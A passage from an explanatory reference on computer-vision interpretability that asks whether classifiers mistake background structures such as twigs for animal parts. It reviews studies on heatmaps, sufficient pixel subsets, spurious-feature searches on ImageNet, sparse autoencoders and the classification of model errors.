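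The tests used two photograph collections, CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species, and Stanford Dogs, which has 20,580 pictures. To check whether a map had found the important pixels, Zhang and colleagues started with a blurred picture and restored 1.8% of the pixels at a time, in the order given by the map. If the map is good, the class score rises early. They also started with the clear picture and blurred the most important pixels first, which should make the score fall early if the map is good.

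| ResNet-50 on birds | Restoring pixels (higher is better) | Blurring pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 36.43 | 18.61 |
| Best earlier contrastive method in the comparison | 40.47 | 11.14 |
| Exchange of parts | 43.02 | 10.27 |

The advantage over the earlier method is small, and another table in the same article gives 9.27 instead of 10.27. The method also wasn't the best in every comparison. With VGG-16 on birds, for example, a different heatmap method did better at restoring pixels (39.26 to 34.25).

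For the beetle, the method might swap twig cells first, which would suggest that the twigs caused the error. But both collections consist of animals that are easily confused with each other, and none of the published numbers are about misleading backgrounds. If the correctly classified photographs also show beetles on twigs, the method could swap one twig for another that happens to suit "beetle" better, because the search favours similar features. This would correct the prediction without showing what was wrong with the first twig.

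### How few pixels are enough

The methods so far look for evidence that makes a difference. One can also ask how little of the picture the classifier needs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) use sufficient input subsets for this (the first author is a different Carter from the one behind the baseball experiment). A subset *S* of a picture's pixels is sufficient for class *k* if

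*p*ₖ(*x*_S) ≥ *τ*

where *x*_S is the picture with every pixel outside *S* replaced by an average value, and *τ* is a chosen threshold such as 0.9. The subset should also be minimal. To find one, their program repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least, then keeps just enough of the last remaining pixels to reach the threshold. For large pictures they used a faster version that masks many pixels at once and may leave a somewhat larger subset.

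On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, subsets averaging less than 5% of the pixels were enough for networks to be 99% confident. A small ResNet classified 92.5% of the test photographs correctly, and it did equally well when given only the 5% of pixels that the program had selected. With a random 5%, it did no better than guessing. Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time.

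Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of the pixels in an ImageNet picture to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the border and outside the object. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a pizza they lay along the plate and the table. Carter and colleagues suspect that bamboo was common in the training photographs of pandas, which would make this an example of co-occurrence.

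If a sufficient subset for "mantis" lay entirely on the twigs, it would prove that those pixels are enough for the answer, but not that the answer depended on them, because the same picture can contain several such subsets. Two versions of the search found pixels in different places on CIFAR-10, and one cluster along the bottom edge came only from how the program broke ties. The subsets are also specific to one network. One ResNet classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained copy of the same design reached only 25.8% on them.

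The subsets also cast some doubt on part resemblance. People see a likeness between twigs and legs because they see whole lines, but a network can confidently classify scattered dots that mean nothing to people. The twigs might raise the "mantis" score through a pattern of such dots, and their likeness to legs would then be a coincidence. CIFAR-10 networks needed even fewer pixels for their wrong answers than for their correct ones, although they were less confident in the wrong ones. A wrong answer may therefore not have a cause that a person would recognise.

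### A procedure for the beetle photograph

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis of these methods, not a published protocol. At every step, one should record the "mantis" logit minus the "beetle" logit as well as the label, because the label can flip after a trivial change when the two classes are as close as in the invented example.

The first step is to map the difference between the "mantis" and "beetle" scores. If the twigs are bright on the map for "mantis" minus "beetle", the suspicion about them is worth testing. If the beetle itself is bright, the classifier has probably confused the two animals, and editing the background won't help. If something else in the background is bright, the remaining steps should use that structure instead of the twigs.

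**2. Painting out the twigs.** If the prediction then changes to "beetle", the wrong answer depended on the twigs. If the difference between the "mantis" and "beetle" scores hardly changes, either the map was wrong about the twigs or the picture contains other evidence for "mantis". Grey paint applied exactly along a twig leaves a grey twig, and a program that fills gaps automatically may draw new twigs because the rest of the picture shows a shrub. It is safer to cover wider patches and repeat the test with several fillings, as Wang and Wang did with blur, black and average colours. Painting out an equal area of leaves shows how much the editing itself changes the scores.

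**3. Twigs alone.** This step covers the beetle, again with a patch wider than its outline. If the classifier still predicts "mantis", and the rest of the shrub doesn't produce that prediction without the twigs, the twigs are a harmful spurious feature in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues. If "mantis" is no longer the top prediction, the twigs may have added just enough evidence to put it first in the original image, perhaps together with the beetle's own legs.

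**4. Pasting the twigs into other photographs.** A few hundred pictures that the classifier doesn't label "mantis" are enough for a rough spurious score like that of Adebayo and colleagues. They should include rooms and streets as well as gardens, and each should have a second version with leaves instead of twigs for comparison. If the classifier's score for "mantis" rises in every setting, the effect doesn't depend on the original photograph. If it rises only among greenery, the classifier probably responds to twigs and scenery together, which suggests co-occurrence.

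**5. Scrambling the twigs' pixels** keeps the colours and the amount of dark material but destroys the lines. If the "mantis" score stays high, the prediction doesn't depend on the twigs' shape, and resemblance to mantis parts becomes an unlikely explanation. Bark colour or a fine texture, probably learned from the backgrounds of mantis photographs, would be a better one. Scrambling also creates new hard edges, so the test should include coarser and finer versions, and a scrambled patch of leaves for comparison.

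If the score for "mantis" falls after scrambling, the network may have mistaken the twigs for legs, or it may have learned to associate twigs with mantises and to recognise twigs by their shape. Replacing the twigs with wires, as suggested earlier, would help to separate these explanations.

| Result | Part resemblance | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| The difference map is bright on the twigs | Possible | Possible |
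| Painting out the twigs gives "beetle" | Possible | Possible |
| The twigs alone give "mantis" | Possible | Possible |
| Pasted twigs raise "mantis" only among greenery | Less likely | More likely |
| Scrambled twigs keep "mantis" high | Unlikely | More likely |
| Scrambled twigs lose the effect | Possible | Possible, if the network knows twigs by their shape |
| Wires of the same shape raise "mantis" | More likely | Less likely, if few training photographs show mantises on wires |
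| Wires have no effect, but twigs do | Less likely | More likely |

Both causes can contribute to the error in the same photograph, so the size of each change's effect matters more than whether it has one. In the invented example, the twigs add 48/49, or about 1, to the difference between the logits. If wires in the same positions added 0.7 and scrambled twigs added 0.2, shape would account for most of the effect. But wires are smoother and shinier than twigs, so it would be worth repeating the test with cracks or pencil lines before relying on the 0.7.

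## Searching a whole dataset for misleading background features

A person can test the twigs in the beetle photograph only if they already suspect them. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs in each class, far too many to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore pick out the network's internal features that raise a class's score, look at the photographs in which each feature is strongest, and decide whether the feature responds to the object or to something around it.

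### Checking the neurons that matter most

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined individual neurons in a robust ResNet-50, a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. The neurons were in the last layer before the class scores. Neurons in a robust network often respond to something a person can recognise. Altering an image to activate one of them more strongly produces visible shapes, rather than the meaningless changes typical of ordinary networks.

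To choose the neurons, they multiplied each neuron's average response by its weight for the class:

importance of neuron *j* for class *k* = *w*ₖⱼ × (average response of neuron *j*)

The average covers the training photographs that the network assigns to class *k*. If a neuron has an average response of 2 and a "mantis" weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the "mantis" logit on average. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes, 1,160 in all.

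For each neuron, five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer was used. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of those photographs, and versions altered to activate it further. The altered versions helped when a heatmap covered two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photograph showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

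The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious, in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Tree branches were a shared feature of the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a small bird, probably because both animals sit on branches and so appear with them in photos.

A judgement based on five photographs might not hold for others. For each spurious neuron, Singla and Feizi therefore took the class's 65 training photographs that activated the neuron most strongly, and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers saw the same thing in both groups.

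The heatmaps could then serve as masks for a noise test that added the most noise to the brightest areas. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the selected pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on surroundings such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the duck lowered it by at most 4.6.

Singla and Feizi found that, across all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the surroundings as from noise on the object. Moayeri and colleagues had found networks more sensitive to the object on average. The choice of photographs may explain part of the difference, since Singla and Feizi tested each spurious feature on the pictures in which it was strongest.

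### Splitting a class score into components

Single neurons are not well suited to this search. ResNet-50 has only 2,048 neurons in its last layer for 1,000 classes, so the same neuron can represent the object in one class and the background in another. The most important neurons for a class may also respond to nearly the same photographs, which leaves other features undetected.

Neuhaus and colleagues use combinations of neurons instead. They find these with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Their version, neural PCA, also starts from a robust ResNet-50 and treats each class separately:

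1. **Weight the features.** For each training photograph *x* of class *k*, multiply every penultimate feature by its weight for the class: *ψ*ₖ(*x*) = *w*ₖ ⊙ *h*(*x*). Here *h*(*x*) is the list of penultimate features, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The entries of *ψ*ₖ(*x*) plus the bias *b*ₖ add up to the logit.
2. **Subtract the class average.** If *m*ₖ is the average of *ψ*ₖ over the class's training photographs, then *ψ*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ describes how one photograph differs from a typical one.
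3. **Find the main directions of variation.** These are the eigenvectors *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on of the covariance matrix *C* = Σₓ (*ψ*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ)(*ψ*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ)ᵀ. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and the class's photographs differ most along the first.
4. **Work out each component's share of the logit.** For component *l*, it is *c*ₗ(*x*) = (sum of the entries of *v*ₗ) × ((*ψ*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ) · *v*ₗ).

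The logit is then a constant plus these shares:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = *b*ₖ + (sum of the entries of *m*ₖ) + Σₗ *c*ₗ(*x*)

Suppose two weighted features, one for thin lines and one for bark, both rise when a photograph contains twigs. In one photograph they are 3 and 4 above the class average. A component with the direction (0.6, 0.8) combines them, and the photograph lies 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 units along it. The entries of the direction add up to 1.4, so the component contributes 5 × 1.4 = 7 to the logit, which equals 3 + 4.

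Neural PCA can merge lines and bark into a single "twigs" component because they tend to appear together in the class's photographs. This is convenient for finding twigs, but the 7 doesn't separate the evidence that comes from their shape from the evidence that comes from their bark.

To see what a component represents, a program starts from a uniformly grey picture *g* and changes it to make the component's contribution as large as possible:

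*z*ₗ = *g* + *δ*, where *δ* maximises *c*ₗ(*g* + *δ*) and has length at most 30

The length limit keeps the change small. If the change were spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, each colour value would shift by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A grey picture contains neither a bird nor twigs, so anything that appears in it comes from what the network has learned. If twigs appear without a bird and the network still confidently classifies the picture as the bird, the twigs are probably a harmful spurious feature.

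For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation and made pictures that maximised each component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose pictures received the highest confidence for that class. The program maximises only the component's contribution, so high confidence is additional evidence that the feature is enough to trigger the class prediction.

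A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten components of every class. For each component, the screen showed the picture made from grey, the five training photographs with the largest contributions, and a Grad-CAM heatmap for each photograph. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. Each class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked them and removed the ones the two disagreed on, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

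Singla and Feizi's approach had produced a longer list when applied to all of ImageNet, with 630 features in 357 classes. Its criteria were weaker, because a feature could qualify on the position of its heatmap alone. Neural PCA did better in a direct comparison on Singla and Feizi's own network. For "hummingbird", the top five components included the feeder, whereas the top five neurons showed similar photographs and did not include it.

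### Twigs, feeders and leaves

The twigs that count toward "indigo bunting" appeared in that class's third component. The program drew them when it started from a grey image, and the heatmaps highlighted them in the training photographs. *Salient ImageNet* lists no spurious feature for this bird or for 45 others of the 100 classes that Neuhaus and colleagues later studied in detail. "Walking stick" and "koala" are also among the classes with none listed.

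Twigs could in principle count as evidence for a bunting because they are thin, like a bird's legs. More likely, they count because they appear alongside buntings in the training photographs, since the reviewers required the feature to recur there.

Four classifiers labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" and a grasshopper among leaves "koala". These errors are closer to the beetle example, because the surroundings affected the label more than the insect in the picture did. Leaves look nothing like a koala, so co-occurrence is again the more likely cause.

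Neuhaus and colleagues found such pictures by sorting the 9 million photographs in OpenImages by a component's contribution. For each feature, they checked the top 625 photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept those that didn't show the object but that the other three classifiers also assigned to the class. This left between 77 and 179 photographs for each feature they illustrate, with the fewest for "hummingbird".

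A feeder doesn't always lead the classifier to answer "hummingbird", although the filtered examples might give that impression. The researchers also gathered ten feeder photographs without using any network to select them, and the robust ResNet-50 labelled six of them "hummingbird". It labelled two others "bee" and "lycaenid", a kind of butterfly, and gave "hummingbird" a probability of almost zero for both. Ten photographs are too few to estimate an error rate.

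### A test set without the objects

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of their 322 features into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It has 75 photographs for each feature, showing the feature without the object. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the feature was present and the object was absent, and at least two of the four classifiers had to predict the object's class anyway.

The score, called the AUC (area under the curve), compares these pictures with ordinary test photographs of the object. For each class, every picture is paired with every photograph, and the score is the share of pairs in which the network gives the photograph the higher probability for the class. Suppose a network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.9 and 0.6 for two photographs of the bird, and 0.7 and 0.1 for two pictures of empty feeders. The bird photograph has the higher probability in three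 of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. A perfect score is 1, and a network that couldn't distinguish the groups would score about 0.5. The table gives the average score over all 100 classes.

| Network | Training photographs | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
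| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L from CLIP | Captioned web pictures, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet only | Not measured | 0.943 |

The training photographs made a larger and more consistent difference than the type of network. ConvNeXt-L's AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.910 when it trained first on the larger ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes. Some of the benefit disappeared when networks then trained on the standard version. More accurate networks generally had higher AUCs, but among networks trained only on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 and had a lower AUC.

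Even after training on the larger ImageNet, networks did poorly on some classes despite better averages. Their AUCs were as low as 0.5 on some classes, and "flagpole", "bakery", "wing" and "pole" remained difficult. A high AUC also doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. A network that gave "hummingbird" a probability of 0.99 for every hummingbird and 0.9 for every empty feeder would have a perfect AUC but mislabel every feeder.

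The robust ResNet-50, one of the four classifiers compared, may have scored unfairly low (0.630) because its components determined which pictures the researchers looked at first. But another robust ResNet-50, from Singla and Feizi's work, reached only 0.651. Robust ResNets had also depended more on backgrounds than ordinary ones in the noise tests by Moayeri and colleagues.

Both searches need a robust network to make readable pictures, so some features on their lists may matter less to the ordinary networks that people use. This is less of a concern for the features in the test set, because several classifiers gave the same wrong label.

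### Removing a component from the score

With these components, the SpuFix repair comes down to one subtraction from the logit:

*f*ₖ(*x*) after repair = *f*ₖ(*x*) − Σₗ max(0, *c*ₗ(*x*))

The sum includes only the components that the reviewers marked as spurious for class *k*. If the "twigs" component contributes 7 to a photograph's logit, the repair lowers that logit by 7. The repair does not change negative contributions because they have a different meaning.

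Other networks have different penultimate features, so their components don't correspond directly. For each marked component, Neuhaus and colleagues choose the direction in the other network's weighted features whose value varies most strongly with the component's contribution over the class's training photographs. The repair then removes the positive part along that direction.

On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. AUC improved for 95 of the 100 classes, most for "bookshop", where it rose from 0.332 to 0.932. The researchers consider part of the lost accuracy a good sign, because cropping removed the object from some test photographs, such as those of pucks.

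The gains were much smaller for stronger networks. VOLO-D5 went from 0.882 to 0.907, and ViT-B trained on the larger ImageNet went from 0.917 to 0.925. SpuFix hardly changed their accuracy, but for most current designs it removes only a small part of the remaining problem.

The researchers had chosen the test pictures partly by using the same components, so the repair could look more effective than it was. To check this, they tested the repair on their ten unfiltered feeder photographs and similar sets for "gondola" and "flagpole".

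| Class and feature | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after | Average probability before | Average probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola: buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole: US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Here, a label counts as wrong only if it names the class in the first column. After the repair, the network labelled several of the flags "parachute" and one "Windsor tie". The standard version of ImageNet has no class for flags, so removing the wrong evidence couldn't produce a correct label.

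### Sparse autoencoders

Neural PCA can find at most 2,048 directions in each class, all at right angles to one another. Many recent studies use a sparse autoencoder instead, a small extra network that rewrites the classifier's internal features as a much longer list in which few entries are active at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the following form for vision transformers:

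*s* = max(0, *A*(*u* − *d*) + *a*)

*û* = *D* *s* + *d*

- *u* is the transformer's list of features for one patch of the picture.
- *s* is the longer list, with 24,576 entries in their examples.
- *û* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *u*.
- *A* and *D* are tables of weights, and *a* and *d* are constants. The autoencoder learns all four.

Training reduces ‖*u* − *û*‖² + *λ* Σ *s*ᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active entries, and *λ* sets the balance between them. As a result, an entry often responds to one recognisable thing, such as blue plumage. Training uses patches from all classes together and needs no labels.

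An experimenter can also change one entry and observe the effect on the network's output. The program converts the edited list back into the transformer's features and adds whatever the first reconstruction had missed, so that only the chosen entry differs. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Stevens and colleagues report that altering features for bird markings with this method changed the predicted species in predictable ways. For the beetle photograph, one could set a "twig" entry to zero and record how far the "mantis" score falls.

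The entries might also help separate the two causes. If the patch with the twig activated an entry that otherwise responds to insect legs, resemblance would be the better explanation. If it activated an entry that responds only to twigs, and that entry raised "mantis", the better explanation would be co-occurrence. Either conclusion depends on knowing what the entry responds to, and a few pictures can be misleading. Stevens and colleagues found an entry for DINOv2, a transformer trained without text, that responded to pictures of Brazil, although the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

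Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how well people understand such entries. They trained autoencoders on patches from bird photographs and other collections. For a survey, they picked two of the most active entries in the bird photographs, one that responded to leafless branches and one that responded to water. Participants saw five photographs with the entry's activity marked on each patch as low, medium or high, and described what they thought the entry responded to. They then predicted its activity in ten new photographs, half of them chosen at random.

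The researchers kept the answers of 16 people. Most recognised branches but described them differently. One mentioned brown, cylindrical twigs, another the texture and shape of bark and branches, and another thought the entry might reflect the bird's habitat or size. To explain a twig error, one would need to tell shape, bark and habitat apart, but the descriptions mix them.

Predicting the activity was harder than naming it. The average correlation between people's predictions and the real activity was 0.51 for branches, where 1 would be perfect. A language model given only written captions of the patches reached 0.66. The survey was small and used conspicuous entries, so people might do worse on typical ones. It also included no classifier, so it is unknown whether the "branches" entry affects any bird's score.

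There is also no reliable shortcut for finding the understandable entries. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard measures of autoencoder interpretability and found little agreement among them. For example, autoencoders could reconstruct the original features very accurately and still score poorly on the interpretability measures.

### Asking a model whether a region is background

Human review is slow, so a multimodal model, which takes in both pictures and text, might do some of it. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026) included this step in a system for describing insects, presented in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*. A sparse autoencoder first selects regions in photographs of insect specimens, and a program draws red boxes around them. The system then prompts the multimodal model to decide whether each box contains a visible body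 part or only background, and to describe the part if there is one. They used the system to produce about 80,000 descriptions of body parts for 19,000 photographs.

The same question could sort the features in a search for misleading backgrounds, but models don't always answer it correctly. In one example, three boxes lay mostly on background. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest by published size of the three models compared, correctly found no body part common to the boxes. Its smaller version described a transparent wing, and GPT-5 mini described a wing, dark jointed legs and a glossy body.

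The experts nevertheless gave GPT-5 mini the highest average rating, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.58 for the large Qwen model. A model can therefore write good descriptions overall and still fail to recognise background. This would be a serious weakness in a search for twigs that look like legs, because the model doing the checking could make the same mistake as the classifier.

Pahuja and colleagues reduce such errors by showing three photographs of the same species and asking only for traits common to all of them. They also keep only autoencoder entries that are more frequent in a species than in its wider genus. Both steps could still miss a background that often appears with one species. The study concerns descriptions of specimens and did not examine why classifiers mislabel insects in the wild.

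### Testing one patch at a time

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* offers a way to search without interpreting any internal features. A common transformer uses 196 patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Because the network can process any number of tokens, one can leave out a single patch entirely instead of painting it grey. The influence of patch *i* is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct class:

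*z*ᵢ = *p* − *p*₋ᵢ

Here *p* is the probability with all patches and *p*₋ᵢ the probability without patch *i*. The researchers then use a bounding box around the object to compute two ratios:

average index = (average *z* outside the box) / (average *z* inside the box)

maximum index = (largest *z* outside the box) / (largest *z* inside the box)

A value above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object. Suppose the box covers 46 patches with an influence of 0.01 each, and one of the 150 patches outside has an influence of 0.03 while the others have none. The maximum index of 3 would make a single important twig obvious, but the twig would be easy to miss with the average index, which is only 0.02.

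On ImageNet, the researchers found that networks of the same design could differ considerably in how much they relied on the background, depending on how they had been trained. In some classes, several networks relied heavily on the background in many photographs, often because of watermarks or other artefacts. These marks look nothing like the objects, which suggests that the networks used them because they often appeared in the same photographs as the objects.

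The method tests each photograph separately, so it can detect a feature that appears only once. But the researchers used photographs that the network had classified correctly and measured influence only on the correct class. In the beetle photograph, removing a twig would lower the score for "mantis" and probably raise the score for "beetle", so the twig's influence on the correct class would be negative and neither index would flag it. Measuring influence on the wrong class would solve this. A box around a harvestman would also include any twigs between its legs, as in the pasting tests.

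### Resemblances that a search by class can miss

In both *Salient ImageNet* and neural PCA, reviewers judge a feature by photographs of the class itself. Suppose no training photograph of a mantis contains a twig, but one component responds to the animal's thin, jointed legs. The picture generated from a grey image would show thin lines, and the strongest training photographs and their heatmaps would show mantis legs. A reviewer would correctly mark the component as part of the object. A twig next to a beetle could still activate the component and raise the "mantis" score, and SpuFix would not remove that contribution.

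The 322 features can't show how often background structures resemble object parts. To get on the list, a feature had to recur in the class's own training photographs without being part of the object, which is almost the definition of co-occurrence. Some of these features may also resemble parts of the object, but the search could not find features that resemble a part without co-occurring with the object.

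Neural PCA can also miss rare features, because it considers only the 128 components with the most variation. Suppose a structure raises one weighted feature by 7 wherever it appears. If it appears in 15% of a class's photographs, as complete feeders do for hummingbirds, the variance it causes is 0.15 × 0.85 × 7², or about 6.2. If it appears in only one photograph out of 1,300, as a single odd twig might, the variance is about 0.04, and it would be very unlikely to get its own component.

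Neuhaus and colleagues sorted millions of photographs by components that people had marked as spurious. A modified search could look more directly for background structures that resemble object parts. One could sort the photographs by a component that people had marked as "mantis legs" and look for high-ranking ones that contain no insect. Brendel and Bethge searched for the most predictive patches in a similar way.

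A person would still need to judge the results, preferably someone who didn't know that the component stood for legs. If that person described the highlighted structures as twigs, cables or cracks, the photographs would be good candidates for the tests with wires and scrambled pixels.

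## How common the error is and whether newer models still make it

The main studies that sort ImageNet errors by type have no category for background structures mistaken for object parts, so they can only suggest rough limits on how often this error happens.

### Sorting the errors of strong classifiers

For *When does dough become a bagel?*, five reviewers examined every apparent mistake that one large vision transformer, ViT-3B, made on about 20,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs. The network agrees with ImageNet's original label 89.5% of the time. The reviewers used newer labels that allow several right answers per picture, which left 676 apparent mistakes. They decided that in 298 of these the network was right, the case was unclear, or the label was wrong. For example, one photograph labelled "bee" showed a bee-fly, and the network had correctly answered "fly".

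The reviewers sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* later sorted the same mistakes with a program that could also leave a mistake unexplained.

| Category | Reviewers | Program | Could it include a twig read as a leg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar classes confused | 64.0% | 59.3% | Yes, if both classes are insects |
| Object missing from the class list, given a similar class | 14.3% | 13.0% | Yes, if a twig passes for a whole stick insect |
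| Untypical example of its class | 7.9% | 3.2% | Possibly, if the insect itself looks unusual |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 8.2% | Yes for the reviewers, hardly ever for the program |
| Unexplained | None | 16.4% | Yes |

If a twig leads the network to answer "harvestman", the mistake most naturally belongs in the reviewers' spurious category, which covers answers that name something absent from the picture. That category had 52 mistakes, about one for every 400 photographs. Many must have other causes. In the published example, the network answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and a mouse but no computer, apparently because these objects often appear together. But the reviewers could have filed a beetle labelled "mantis" under similar classes, even if twigs contributed to the error. One in 400 therefore indicates the scale but is not a strict upper limit. It is well below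 the 3% of photographs in which backgrounds misled a much weaker network on ImageNet-9.

The program is even less suited to finding twigs. It classifies a mistake as spurious only if the wrong answer and a correct label form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in other photographs. ImageNet has no class for twigs, so a twig can't be part of a pair. A beetle labelled "mantis" would be classified as spurious only if beetles and mantises had appeared together in more than one photograph. Otherwise the program would treat the two as similar classes or leave the mistake unexplained.

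The reviewers and the program also differed on which mistakes were spurious. Of the 52 mistakes the reviewers classed as spurious, the program also classed only 7 as spurious and left 23 unexplained. For a second network, it matched the reviewers on 8 of 32. Overall agreement was much higher, at 73.1% of the mistakes the program could explain, but mainly because both found many confusions between similar classes.

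Across 962 networks, the share of errors that the program classed as spurious stayed roughly constant for animals and other organisms as accuracy improved, but rose for artefacts, reaching 15% in the best networks. Confusions between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the errors on organisms. Backgrounds therefore seem to be a minor cause of the remaining animal errors, although the method ignores twigs and could miss errors they cause.

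Large networks still make mistakes based on resemblance. ViT-3B labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because they were shaped a little like puzzle pieces. The reviewers counted this among the 40.7% of mistakes that a person who knows the classes would find obviously wrong. However, the dough was the labelled object, not part of the background.

### Backgrounds that differ from the usual ones

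*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) describes the photographs rather than the errors. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three typical ones from its class, which were those ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They then marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, texture or another object blocking the view.

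The annotators ticked "background" for about 80% of the photographs, which made it nearly useless for explaining errors. The researchers therefore used the annotators' written descriptions to pick one main difference per photograph. They then calculated, for each kind of difference:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with that difference) / (1 − accuracy on all photographs)

If a network classifies 80% of all photographs correctly but only 70% of those with an unusual texture, its error ratio for texture is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Most networks did comparatively well when the main difference was background or pose, but worse with unusual textures, unusual breeds or subtypes, and partly blocked objects. This pattern held across different designs and training methods.

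The result is weak evidence about twigs, because "background" here means a background unlike the typical one. If the three typical photographs all show stick insects on twigs, another photograph of a stick insect on twigs gets no tick, even if the twigs strongly affect its score. Some photographs that did get a tick have harmless backgrounds, such as a plain wall. A twig lying across an insect would count as a blocking object, and it might cause an error just by hiding the insect.

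Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's own labels were less accurate for the same kinds of photographs that the best networks got wrong, so some of the networks' apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

### Wrong labels on animals

The labels are particularly unreliable for wild animals. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 specialists to check all 13,450 validation photographs in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes, and the specialists found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. ViT-3B, a strong network, disagrees with ImageNet's label on a similar share of all validation photographs, 10.5%.

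Birds had the fewest wrong labels (7%) and reptiles the most (27%). In 16 classes, at least half the photographs showed something else. Luccioni and Rolnick noticed many mistakes among insects and other arthropods and attribute them to the public's unfamiliarity with these animals. In the class "centipede", 60% of the photographs were mislabeled, and most of these showed millipedes or furry caterpillars. The original annotators had no special training, and the pictures came from image searches that relied on the photographers' own descriptions.

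If a network labels one of those caterpillars anything other than "centipede", the answer counts as an error, and someone looking for the cause might blame the stems behind the animal. But the network may have been right, or made a different mistake from the one recorded. A network that answers "centipede" is marked correct, so wrong labels can also hide real errors.

The training photographs came from the same kind of search, so they probably contain similar mistakes. A network trained on furry caterpillars labelled "centipede" could learn to treat fine hairs as evidence for that class. It might then mistake more background structures for a centipede's legs. Bad labels could cause part resemblance in this way, but none of these studies tested that.

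A further 4.5% of the photographs contained more than one kind of animal, and 2.2% were too blurry to identify. A specialist would need to confirm what the insect is before any insect error is counted as a background error.

### Scores on ImageNet-A since 2019

Scores on ImageNet-A rose from 2–3% for ordinary convolutional networks in 2019 to about 54% for the best detector in 2021. High scores were still unusual in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, where 801 of the 962 networks scored below 30%. Many networks with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored close to zero, but above that level ImageNet-A accuracy rose quickly. Network size seemed to be the main reason.

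A higher score on ImageNet-A doesn't show that a network has stopped mistaking twigs for legs, because the score combines errors with many causes. If twigs caused the errors in 100 of the 7,500 photographs, a network with 90% accuracy could still get all 100 wrong, since it gets 750 wrong in total.

The network may also give the right answer while the twigs still count toward the wrong class. In the invented example of the beetle on a shrub, "mantis" won by 56 to 40. If a newer network got twice as much evidence from each beetle cell, "beetle" would win by 80 to 56, but the twigs would still add 48 to the "mantis" total. With 19 twig cells instead of 12, "mantis" would win by 84 to 80.

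The researchers picked photographs that fooled two ResNet-50 networks, so the set may leave out backgrounds that would fool a newer network. A fairer comparison would repeat the selection with the newer network. The photographs also came from public websites, so some may be in the training data of networks trained on billions of web pictures.

For the best networks, the program could explain at most half of the remaining errors on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 85% of those on ordinary ImageNet. It attributed no more than 6.2% of the errors on artefacts to spurious correlations, but if a network mistook a twig for a leg, the program's rules would often leave that error unexplained.

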